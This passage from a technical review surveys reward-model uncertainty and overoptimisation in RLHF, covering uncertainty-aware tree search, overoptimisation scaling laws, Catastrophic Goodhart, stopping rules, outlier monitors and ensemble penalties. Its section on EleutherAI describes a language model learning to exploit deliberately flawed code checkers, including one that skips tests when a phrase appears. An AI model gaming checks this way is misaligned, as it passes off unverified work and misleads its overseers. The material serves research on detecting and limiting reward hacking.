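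A simple average of the heads reached 55.4 per cent accuracy in best-of-16 selection, so the two updates together added about 1.1 points. BetaPRM selected better answers than the standard model despite a worse Brier score, because selection depends only on how candidates for the same problem rank. These figures do not show whether BayesianPRM's belief is more spread out at the steps it scores wrongly.

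### Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search

A process reward model can guide a search while the policy stays fixed. At each step the policy proposes several continuations, the reward model scores them, and the search extends the most promising. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma et al., 2026) gives an example from the MATH dataset in which a step with a calculation error scored 0.85 and a correct one scored 0.76. With dropout switched on during scoring, the variance of the score was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one. On 50 MATH problems, the variance was also higher for solutions from a policy unlike the source of the reward model's training data.

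Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search (UATS), scores each candidate seven times with dropout and calls it uncertain if the spread exceeds 0.003. This threshold presumably applies to the variance, since the reliable step in their example has a variance of 0.001. An uncertain candidate receives more scoring passes only if an optimistic estimate of its reward comes within 0.04 of the best reliable candidate's average. The search then divides the next continuations among all candidates according to their average scores. Generating one step took about as long as 18 scoring passes, so the extra passes add fairly little time.

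One version keeps these settings fixed. In the adaptive version, a small controller chooses them at each step, based on the scores, their uncertainty, the search depth and the remaining budget. Song and colleagues trained the controller with a reward for correct final answers and a small penalty for computation.

UATS uses uncertainty to choose which steps to score again, but does not subtract it from the reward. If the wrong step in the example still averages 0.85 after more passes, it stays ahead of the correct step and receives about 61 per cent of the new continuations under the fixed settings. Subtracting one standard deviation would reverse the order, giving 0.67 for the wrong step and 0.73 for the correct one. But a penalty would also discard correct steps written in an unusual style, which UATS is meant to recover.

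#### The claim about regret

Regret here is the chance of success that a search loses by not choosing the best candidate at every step. Song and colleagues claim that it grows linearly with the number of steps $T$ in ordinary search, and more slowly in uncertainty-aware search. The result for ordinary search makes three assumptions:

- At each step there is a chance $\varepsilon$ that the candidates include one unlike the reward model's training data.
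- When they do, the search chooses wrongly with probability at least $\rho$. Otherwise it always chooses correctly.
- Every wrong choice lowers the final chance of success by at least $\Delta$.

The expected loss is then at least $T\varepsilon\rho\Delta$. This linear growth in $T$ follows almost directly from the assumption that every mistake adds at least a fixed amount to the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the loss would exceed 1 after 200 steps. Since the loss is a probability, the assumptions cannot hold for arbitrarily long solutions.

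The second result assumes that the search can draw independent reward models whose average score equals the true reward. At step $t$, the search draws $K_t$ of them and adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t / K_t}$ to each candidate's average. If $K_t$ grows at least in proportion to $t$, the total loss is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{T\ln T}$.

Every candidate at a given step gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't affect which one is chosen. The improvement comes from averaging a growing number of scores, which are assumed to be right on average. That assumption rules out shared errors, such as a flawed step that every version of the reward model overrates. Dropout passes through one trained network may not satisfy it, because more passes only bring the average closer to that network's own mean score. The bound is also loose for solutions of ordinary length. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $K_t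 = t$ and 20 steps, its main term allows a loss of 2.6, although no loss can exceed 1.

#### The search results

Song and colleagues tested 15 combinations of policy and reward model, using 4 to 256 candidate solutions. The table averages over all of them. DORA, the strongest of the other methods, divides the search among different lines of reasoning.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
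| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| UATS, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| UATS, adaptive | 72.4% | 17.4% |

Song and colleagues report 73.7 per cent for the adaptive version on MATH-500, but their results for the 15 combinations average 72.4 per cent. The adaptive version beat DORA in every combination on both benchmarks. The fixed version did slightly worse than DORA in one combination on MATH-500.

Removing dropout from the fixed version lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 87.7 to 85.6 per cent when the policy and the reward model both came from the Qwen2.5 family. With a Llama policy and *Math-Shepherd*'s reward model, accuracy fell from 64.5 to 57.7 per cent. The larger drop for the mismatched pair is consistent with uncertainty mattering more on unfamiliar solutions. But removing dropout also removes the benefit of averaging several scores. Giving every candidate the same number of extra passes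 would show how much of the gain comes from directing those passes at uncertain steps.

### A wrong step that looks certain

The step with high uncertainty can differ from the step with the error. In an invented example, a policy has to solve $\sqrt{x+5} = x-1$, whose answer is 4. It squares the right-hand side incorrectly, and its later steps follow correctly from that mistake.

| Step | Text | Score | Standard deviation |
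|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The right-hand side cannot be negative, so $x \ge 1$ | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Squaring gives $x+5 = x^2+1$ (wrong) | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 3 | So $x^2-x-4 = 0$ | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 4 | So $x = (1\pm\sqrt{17})/2$ | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Only the positive root fits, so $x \approx 2.56$ | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Step 2 resembles thousands of correct lines of algebra, so the reward model's uncertainty is low. It rises when the mistake leads to an equation and roots that are unusual for this kind of exercise.

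| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| First rise above 0.10 | Step 3 |
| Maximum | Step 4, at 0.20 |
| Average | 0.11 for the whole solution, with no location |

None of the three identifies step 2, though the first rise comes closest. UATS would not score step 2 again, because the step's variance of 0.0009 is below the threshold. The average would at least distinguish this solution from one whose steps all have a standard deviation of 0.04.

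These differences matter when a search tries to repair the solution. Li and colleagues cut a solution at the first step where the score minus a multiple of the standard deviation falls below a threshold, or at the most uncertain step if no step does. With a multiple of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the cut comes at step 4. The search keeps steps 1 to 3 and samples new continuations from there, so each one starts from the wrong equation. Cutting at the first rise keeps steps 1 and 2, which also include the wrong equation.

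Going back one step further would work here, but in other solutions the uncertainty may rise long after the mistake, or without any mistake at all. When the answer is known, sampling new continuations is a more direct way to find the error. If 90 per cent succeed from step 1 but only 10 per cent from step 2, step 2 is probably wrong. If the completer often rechecks earlier algebra, that drop would be smaller and the error harder to find.

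## Uncertainty as the policy moves away from its starting point

A search over reasoning steps can handle a doubtful step without changing the policy. Training does change the policy, and a developer wants to know how far training can go before higher scores stop indicating better answers. The easiest guide to obtain is the policy's distance from its starting point, which requires no new labels. This guide is crude, because a policy can move far without harm or develop serious errors after a small change.

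### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes along the training path. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. All the models came from the GPT-3 family, so they are small and old by current standards.

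With both methods, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward, measured relative to the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Larger reward models have a smaller $\beta$, which delays the fall.

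For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each point on the curve corresponds to a number of samples. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d = 2$ if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Answers sampled ($n$) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
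| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

In the last row, the chosen answer is on average no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues did not test that far. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it with up to 60,000 samples, and its predictions held up.

The formula for PPO fits the path except near the start, where it cannot be right because its slope is infinite. It peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d \approx 2.7$, a KL divergence of 7.4. The same formula describes DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's preferences as the stand-in for true reward, and reports that the formula has half the error of a curve that is quadratic in the KL divergence.

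Ordinary noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of each extra point of reward-model score is real improvement. Such noise exaggerates progress but never causes the true reward to fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers outside the reward model's training distribution, such as answers padded beyond the lengths in the data.

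If so, refitting the reward model on fresh comparisons during training should postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a PPO run into $k$ equal stretches, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. At $d = 4$ with the coefficients above, two stretches would raise it from 1.2 to 2.6. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They did not test the predicted gain, and the formula must fail for very short stretches.

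### Why distance is not error

In PPO runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root $d$ therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so it can serve as a path length. However, $d$ depends only on the two ends of the path, so it would be zero for a policy that moved away and then returned to its starting point.

The KL divergence from the reference policy also does not depend on the reward model. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a greeting that the reference policy writes one time in a thousand. Its KL divergence is 6.9, even if the greeting affects neither the proxy nor the true reward. A policy that gives a certain worthless answer 1 per cent of the time, when the reference policy gives it once in a million, has a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000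 points, the average proxy reward rises by 10 without any real benefit.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve gold reward and to reach the point where it declined. The divergence at which gold reward peaks for best-of-$n$ may therefore be an early stage for PPO. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although PPO peaked at a higher gold reward.

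Distance is a better guide within a single method. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence when trained against the same reward model. A developer who has measured the peak in one run could therefore stop a similar run at about the same distance. But finding the peak the first time requires the true reward or a good substitute.

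A KL penalty doesn't remove that requirement. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. At a given distance, it raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably raise the gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

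The worthless answer with the huge score raises the question of how much unearned reward a policy can gain while its KL divergence from its starting point stays small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) addresses this by writing the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

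The construction raises the total probability of all answers with a proxy reward above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$, so these answers contribute at least $c$ to the average proxy reward. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for $c = 10$, first when the probability of a proxy reward above $t$ under the reference policy is $1/t^2$ (a heavy tail), and then when it is $e^{-t}$ (a light tail).

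| Threshold $t$ | New frequency of such answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, raising the average reward by ten points takes about ten units of KL divergence wherever the threshold lies. With the heavy tail, the divergence needed falls towards zero as the threshold rises, because extreme scores are common enough that making them slightly more frequent adds little divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed proxy reward and any target, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

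Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so if the heavy tail comes from the errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's average true reward is no better than the reference policy's. The paper's title refers to this outcome and to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

By contrast, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors differ in the same way when one keeps only the answers that score above a threshold and raises the threshold. These results also cover heavy-tailed noise, which Gao and colleagues left out of their noise calculation by assuming normal or tightly bounded noise. Such noise can make true reward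 fall even when the reward model has no systematic bias.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies in practice. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal in most of these tests. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but compatible with a light tail.

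Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched directly for sequences with a high Starling score. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own answers, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that gave it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and would raise its average score by about 0.02 points, which is very little for that much divergence. This is reassuring, but only for these two models and this search method. A stronger search might find sequences that raise the score more for the same divergence, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

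The theorem also proves only that the bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty more likely leads to high proxy reward at a large KL divergence, where true reward may rise too. Capping the reward prevents the catastrophe altogether. The favourable theorem assumes that errors are independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues note that real reward models seem to violate this assumption.

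The bottom row of the table is the most troubling for anyone monitoring a run. Only one answer in 100,000 is an exploit, so a sample of 1,000 answers has a 1 per cent chance of containing one. The sample's average KL divergence and average reward uncertainty would almost always look normal.

### A path that bends at a boundary

KL divergence doesn't measure the direction in which a policy moves. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this direction to explain why true reward first rises and then falls, and to derive a rule for when to stop, in tasks with a finite number of states and actions.

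They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$ represents a policy as a point in space, with one coordinate for each state-action pair. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a policy that stays in one state and repeats one action has an occupancy of 10 for that pair and 0 for all others. A policy's total expected reward is a weighted sum of its occupancies, $J_R(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$, where the vector $R$ lists the reward for each pair.

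The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat sides, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. Training on a reward means moving through this solid in the direction that raises the weighted sum fastest. Some changes to a reward don't affect that direction. For instance, adding a constant to every entry raises the total equally for all policies. Karwowski and colleagues remove these irrelevant parts with a projection, $M$. The distance between a proxy reward $R_1$ and the true reward $R_0$ is the angle between $MR_1$ and $MR_0$. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

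In an example drawn as a flat map, the proxy reward increases fastest towards the north, and the true reward increases fastest 30 degrees west of north. A policy in the interior of the solid can go straight north. If both reward vectors have length 1, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy reward and $\cos 30^\circ = 0.87$ to the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the solid, where some action has a frequency of zero and cannot become rarer. The policy can still gain proxy reward, but only by moving along that side.

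| Direction along the side | Proxy gain per unit | True gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 45° east of north | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 60° east of north | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70° east of north | 0.34 | −0.17 |

The proxy reward rises in every row. The true reward falls once the path's direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's. The path may reach several sides in turn and bends further from the proxy's direction at each one, so the risk grows as training continues. When the angle between the two rewards is smaller, the path can bend further before the true reward starts to fall.

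### Deriving the stopping rule

The developer knows the proxy reward but not the true one. Suppose, however, that the angle between them is at most $\theta$. Let $\psi$ be the angle between the projected proxy reward and the next step of training, from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$. The proxy gain from that step is

$$J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i) = \|MR_1\| \; \|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\| \; \cos\psi$$

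The true reward falls if its own direction is more than 90 degrees from the step. In the worst case it lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\psi + \theta$ from the step. Some permitted true reward therefore falls exactly when $\psi + \theta > 90^\circ$, which is the same as $\cos\psi < \sin\theta$. Dividing the proxy gain by the distance travelled and substituting gives the rule. Stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

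$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|MR_1\|$$

The rule is to stop when the proxy gain per unit of occupancy distance drops below a set fraction of its largest possible value. At an angle of 30 degrees, the fraction is one half. In the following run, the projected proxy reward has length 2, so the threshold is 1.

| Step | Proxy gain | Occupancy distance | Gain per unit |
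|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The developer should keep the policy reached after step 3. If the assumed angle were 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.68 and training would continue past step 4. If it were 45 degrees, the threshold would be 1.41 and training would end after step 2.

On a path of steepest ascent, the gain per unit never increases, so once it falls below the threshold it stays there. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule then selects the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. This is again pessimism. Unlike the region of plausible rewards that Zhu and colleagues derive from comparison data, the cone of width $\theta$ is equally wide in every direction, because a single number represents everything unknown about the reward.

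### What stopping early costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on gridworlds, a gridworld with a cliff, randomly generated tasks and tree-shaped tasks. In each task they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies at different angles from it. They trained on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. That share depends on how they drew the tasks and rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a reward model fitted to human choices would fail.

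The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it also reduced the true reward obtained, by an average of between 10 per cent in the random tasks and 44 per cent in the cliff tasks. The median loss in the random tasks was only about 0.1 per cent, so a minority of large losses produced most of the average. In the cliff tasks the median was above 40 per cent. Losses were smaller when the angle was small.

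The map shows where these losses come from. If the true reward points 30 degrees *east* of north, moving along the side at 70 degrees east increases the true reward by 0.77 per unit of distance. The rule still stops there because the proxy reward doesn't distinguish this case from the harmful one.

In these experiments the researchers had created both reward functions and could calculate the angle, but in practice a developer has to assume it. Assuming too large an angle only reduces the reward the policy achieves, but if the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy may end up no better than with no stopping rule.

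Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, but the estimate depends heavily on which behaviour the experts judge. Suppose a task has 1,000 combinations of state and action, each with a reward of 1 or −1. The proxy and the true reward agree on 990 of them and are opposite on the other 10, which the reference policy never visits. Ignoring the projection, the angle between the two rewards is 11.5 degrees. An expert who checks only what the reference policy does will find perfect agreement and estimate the angle as zero. The threshold is then zero, and training continues as long as the proxy reward rises, even if all the remaining gains come from the 10 combinations where the proxy has the wrong sign.

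A reader raised a related objection in the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post that introduced the paper. The reader argued that if a proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere, optimising it loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true reward. In the familiar disasters, the reader said, the proxy breaks down completely in a new situation, as when Soviet factories met their quotas by making many tiny, useless nails. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, whereas two rewards often seem close only on the ones that people have seen. By the paper's measure, such rewards may have been far apart from the start. This defends the theorem, but the angle is still hard for a developer to measure.

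Another reader expected the rule to stop almost immediately. In the game *Mario*, rewards for moving right and for falling into a pit may both increase at first, so a cautious agent would halt before the first pit. A reply pointed out that a bound on the angle excludes rewards too strongly opposed to the proxy. How early the rule stops therefore depends again on the assumed angle. The measured losses are also well short of total.

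A language model can produce too many texts to list, so a developer could only approximate the occupancy measure from samples. Karwowski and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates. A third reader doubted that training a language model resembles steepest ascent through the space of occupancy measures at all.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

A more practical approach is to look at where the policy's answers fall in a reward model's internal representations. AdvPO, described earlier, measures an answer's distance from the comparison data in the reward model's final layer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead measures an answer's distance from the starting policy's answers, in a representation trained for the purpose.

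The InfoRM reward model contains an information bottleneck. An encoder turns each answer into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers, and a small network predicts the reward from a random draw from that distribution. The training loss falls as the model predicts human preferences better, and rises as each distribution moves away from a fixed standard one. Storing details that don't help to predict preferences therefore raises the loss. The aim is to drop features such as length while keeping the ones that raters care about.

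Miao and colleagues then compute what they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP, in four steps:

1. Run answers from the starting policy and from the current policy through the encoder, which gives a vector $s$ for each.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the starting policy's vectors, and then the squared distance of each new answer, $D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$.
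3. Find the probability that an answer from the starting policy would be at least this far away, assuming that its vectors follow a normal distribution.
4. Report the share of new answers for which this probability is below a cut-off such as 0.01.

If the representation had ten dimensions, the squared distance would average 10 for the starting policy's answers, and the cut-off would be about 23.2. About 1 per cent of those answers would exceed it by chance, so an unchanged policy would have a MOP of about 1 per cent. The true false-alarm rate may differ, because the researchers discard unusual answers from the starting policy to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution.

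The experiments used PPO to train policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Late in these runs, GPT-4 chose the trained policy's answers over the starting policy's less often. GPT-4 separately labelled individual answers as hacked or normal, and the hacked ones lay much further from the starting policy's answers, although plain Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not separate the two groups well.

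InfoRM can monitor a run that uses another reward model, since it only needs the policy's answers. In a direct comparison, outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. The link between unfamiliarity and exploitation thus depends on how the representation was learned, and a developer who applied the same formula to a standard reward model could get a misleading alarm.

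The evidence also depends heavily on GPT-4. Miao and colleagues had no gold reward for these runs and told GPT-4 to look for known symptoms, namely excessive caution, irrelevant answers, and wordy or repetitive text. An exploit with other symptoms would count as normal. MOP is lowest in the version of the method that also penalises distance in InfoRM's representation during training. Training a policy to reduce the same distance should produce a low MOP, so the low value is weak evidence that exploitation has decreased.

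### Estimating exploit rates while they are low

MOP rises only after a noticeable share of answers has changed. An exploit that appears in one answer out of 10,000 cannot be detected against a background of 1 per cent, even though reinforcement learning may already have begun to strengthen it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure the rates of such exploits before they became common.

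Sampling directly takes too long when exploits are rare, so EleutherAI used importance sampling. The method starts the model's reasoning with a few words that make an exploit more likely, lets the model finish, and then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. With $m$ attempts on a problem, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

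Here $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model would write the opening $y_i$, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the source of the openings would produce it. If an opening is a million times rarer in the model than in the source, each exploit that follows it counts as a millionth of an exploit.

The openings need to resemble what the model would write and also lead to exploits. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model, the "donor", on exploits with the reasoning left out. The donor then wrote its own reasoning when it solved problems, and EleutherAI used the first words of that reasoning as openings. The group calls this reasoning interpolation.

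The test used programming problems with deliberately flawed checkers, such as one that skips all tests if the code contains a certain phrase. A second, secure checker tested whether solutions that passed were correct. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on one set of exploit types and measured its behaviour on others. The true rates came from up to 64 ordinary attempts per problem.

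| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

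Estimates can exceed 100 per cent because a few attempts with large correction factors can dominate the sum. The early errors matter more. In a training run of 10 million answers, the estimate at checkpoint 1 implies 0.03 exploits, which would seem safe to ignore, but the measured rate implies about 2,900. EleutherAI concludes that the method cannot certify that a run is unlikely to lead to exploitation.

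The early estimates are too low because the openings contain deliberate reasoning about how to fool the checker. The method therefore mostly measures deliberate exploitation, while accidental exploits are more common at this stage. At checkpoint 15, 62.5 per cent of the 56 exploits that EleutherAI examined contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". In these cases the model wrote code that happened to pass the flawed checker, without reasoning about how to fool it. By checkpoint 44 the share had fallen to 16.7 per cent of 192 exploits.

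The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether an exploit type's rate would ever exceed 10 per cent. It did in 6 of the 16 cases. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case that exceeded 10 per cent has a steeper slope than a randomly chosen case that didn't.

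| Source of the openings | AUC up to about checkpoint 5 | AUC up to about checkpoint 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor copied from the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor from a different model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

A simpler method, which tracked how probable the model found some example exploits, scored 0.50 and 0.45, no better than chance.

EleutherAI acknowledges that a perfect score on this test is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 10 cases that stayed below the threshold, 8 came from control models that had never trained on exploits. Pairing each of the 10 with each of the 6 that reached it gives 60 pairs, and 48 of them only require telling an exploit-trained model from a control. A method that did this perfectly and guessed on the other 12 pairs would score 0.90.

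The models also learned from worked examples of exploits, which gave a smoother learning curve than reinforcement learning would. In a real run, a developer would have to tell which exploits within a single policy will spread. Some may be of a type for which nobody has prepared a donor.

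## Penalising, stopping and asking: what is done with the estimate

An uncertainty estimate has no effect on a policy until a developer acts on it. Most methods lower the reward for answers whose reward is uncertain. Others keep the policy close to text similar to the reward model's training data, or stop training early, as the angle-based rule does. A developer can also send doubtful cases to a better judge, which costs more but doesn't require assuming that an unfamiliar answer is bad.

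### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of three to ten reward models and, like Gao and colleagues, measured true reward with a gold model. They compared three ways of combining the members' scores into one reward. The simplest takes the mean, worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

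Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score an answer at 3 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 2.2, the lowest score is −1, and the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 0.78. The mean still gives a high reward to an exploit that most members overrate, while taking the lowest score means that one badly trained member can give a good answer a low reward. Coste and colleagues found that both pessimistic rules, the lowest score and the variance penalty, reduced overoptimisation, but there was no principled way to choose between them or to set $\lambda$.

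### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula. They replace the reward model's score for an answer with a distribution $p$ over the rewards it might deserve. An imaginary adversary then picks another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a price for moving away from $p$:

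$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty in the training objective, which also serves as the adversary's price. To find the minimum, define

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

This is $p$ with more weight on low rewards. Writing $p$ in terms of $Q^*$ turns the expression in braces into $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \tau \log Z$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the adversary's best choice is $Q^*$, and the reward becomes

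$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this simplifies to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

The table applies this to two answers with $\tau = 0.5$.

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 |

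If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the exact solution to the training objective makes A about 7 times as likely as B when it uses only the means. With the penalty, it makes B about 245 times as likely as A.

For an ensemble, $p$ puts equal weight on each member's score. The next table uses the earlier answer, which eight members score 3 and two score −1.

| KL weight $\tau$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance over $2\tau$ |
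|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.64 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −12.0 |

The exact formula approaches the mean of 2.2 as $\tau$ grows and the lowest score, −1, as $\tau$ shrinks. The variance penalty comes from treating the scores as normally distributed. This works well for large $\tau$, but for small $\tau$ it can give a reward far below every member's score, which no weighted average of the scores could produce.

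Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as the default, because small ensembles estimate the finer shape of the distribution badly. Small ensembles also estimate the variance badly, with a relative error of about 71 per cent for five members. Answer A has a variance of 4, but estimates of 1.2 and 6.8 would not be unusual, and they would put the answer's reward at 1.8 and −3.8 respectively.

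The formula $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$ removes the need to tune the penalty only if the adversary and the policy use the same $\tau$. Hahami and colleagues assume this "for simplicity", but note that the two weights have different purposes and need not be equal. The right $\lambda$ also depends on calibration. If the reported standard deviation is half of what it should be, the penalty is a quarter of its proper size. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether $1/(2\tau)$ works better than a tuned value.

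Probability theory alone does not require pessimism either. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version, in which $e^{r/\tau}$ is proportional to the chance that an answer is "optimal". Averaging this chance over the possible rewards gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\tau)$, so uncertainty *raises* the reward, and answer A gets 7 points instead of −1. The exponential makes a possible high reward count for more than an equally likely low one. The argument for subtracting uncertainty is that training searches for answers that the reward model overrates, so a high and uncertain score is more likely to be too high than too low.

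### A variance penalty on a long trajectory

Hahami and colleagues define their formula for a single answer, but on a longer trajectory the effect of the penalty depends on whether the developer applies it before or after summing the rewards. In the earlier example, a reward model overrates a stock phrase by 0.1 each time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the same error at every step. With $\tau = 0.5$, the penalty equals the variance.

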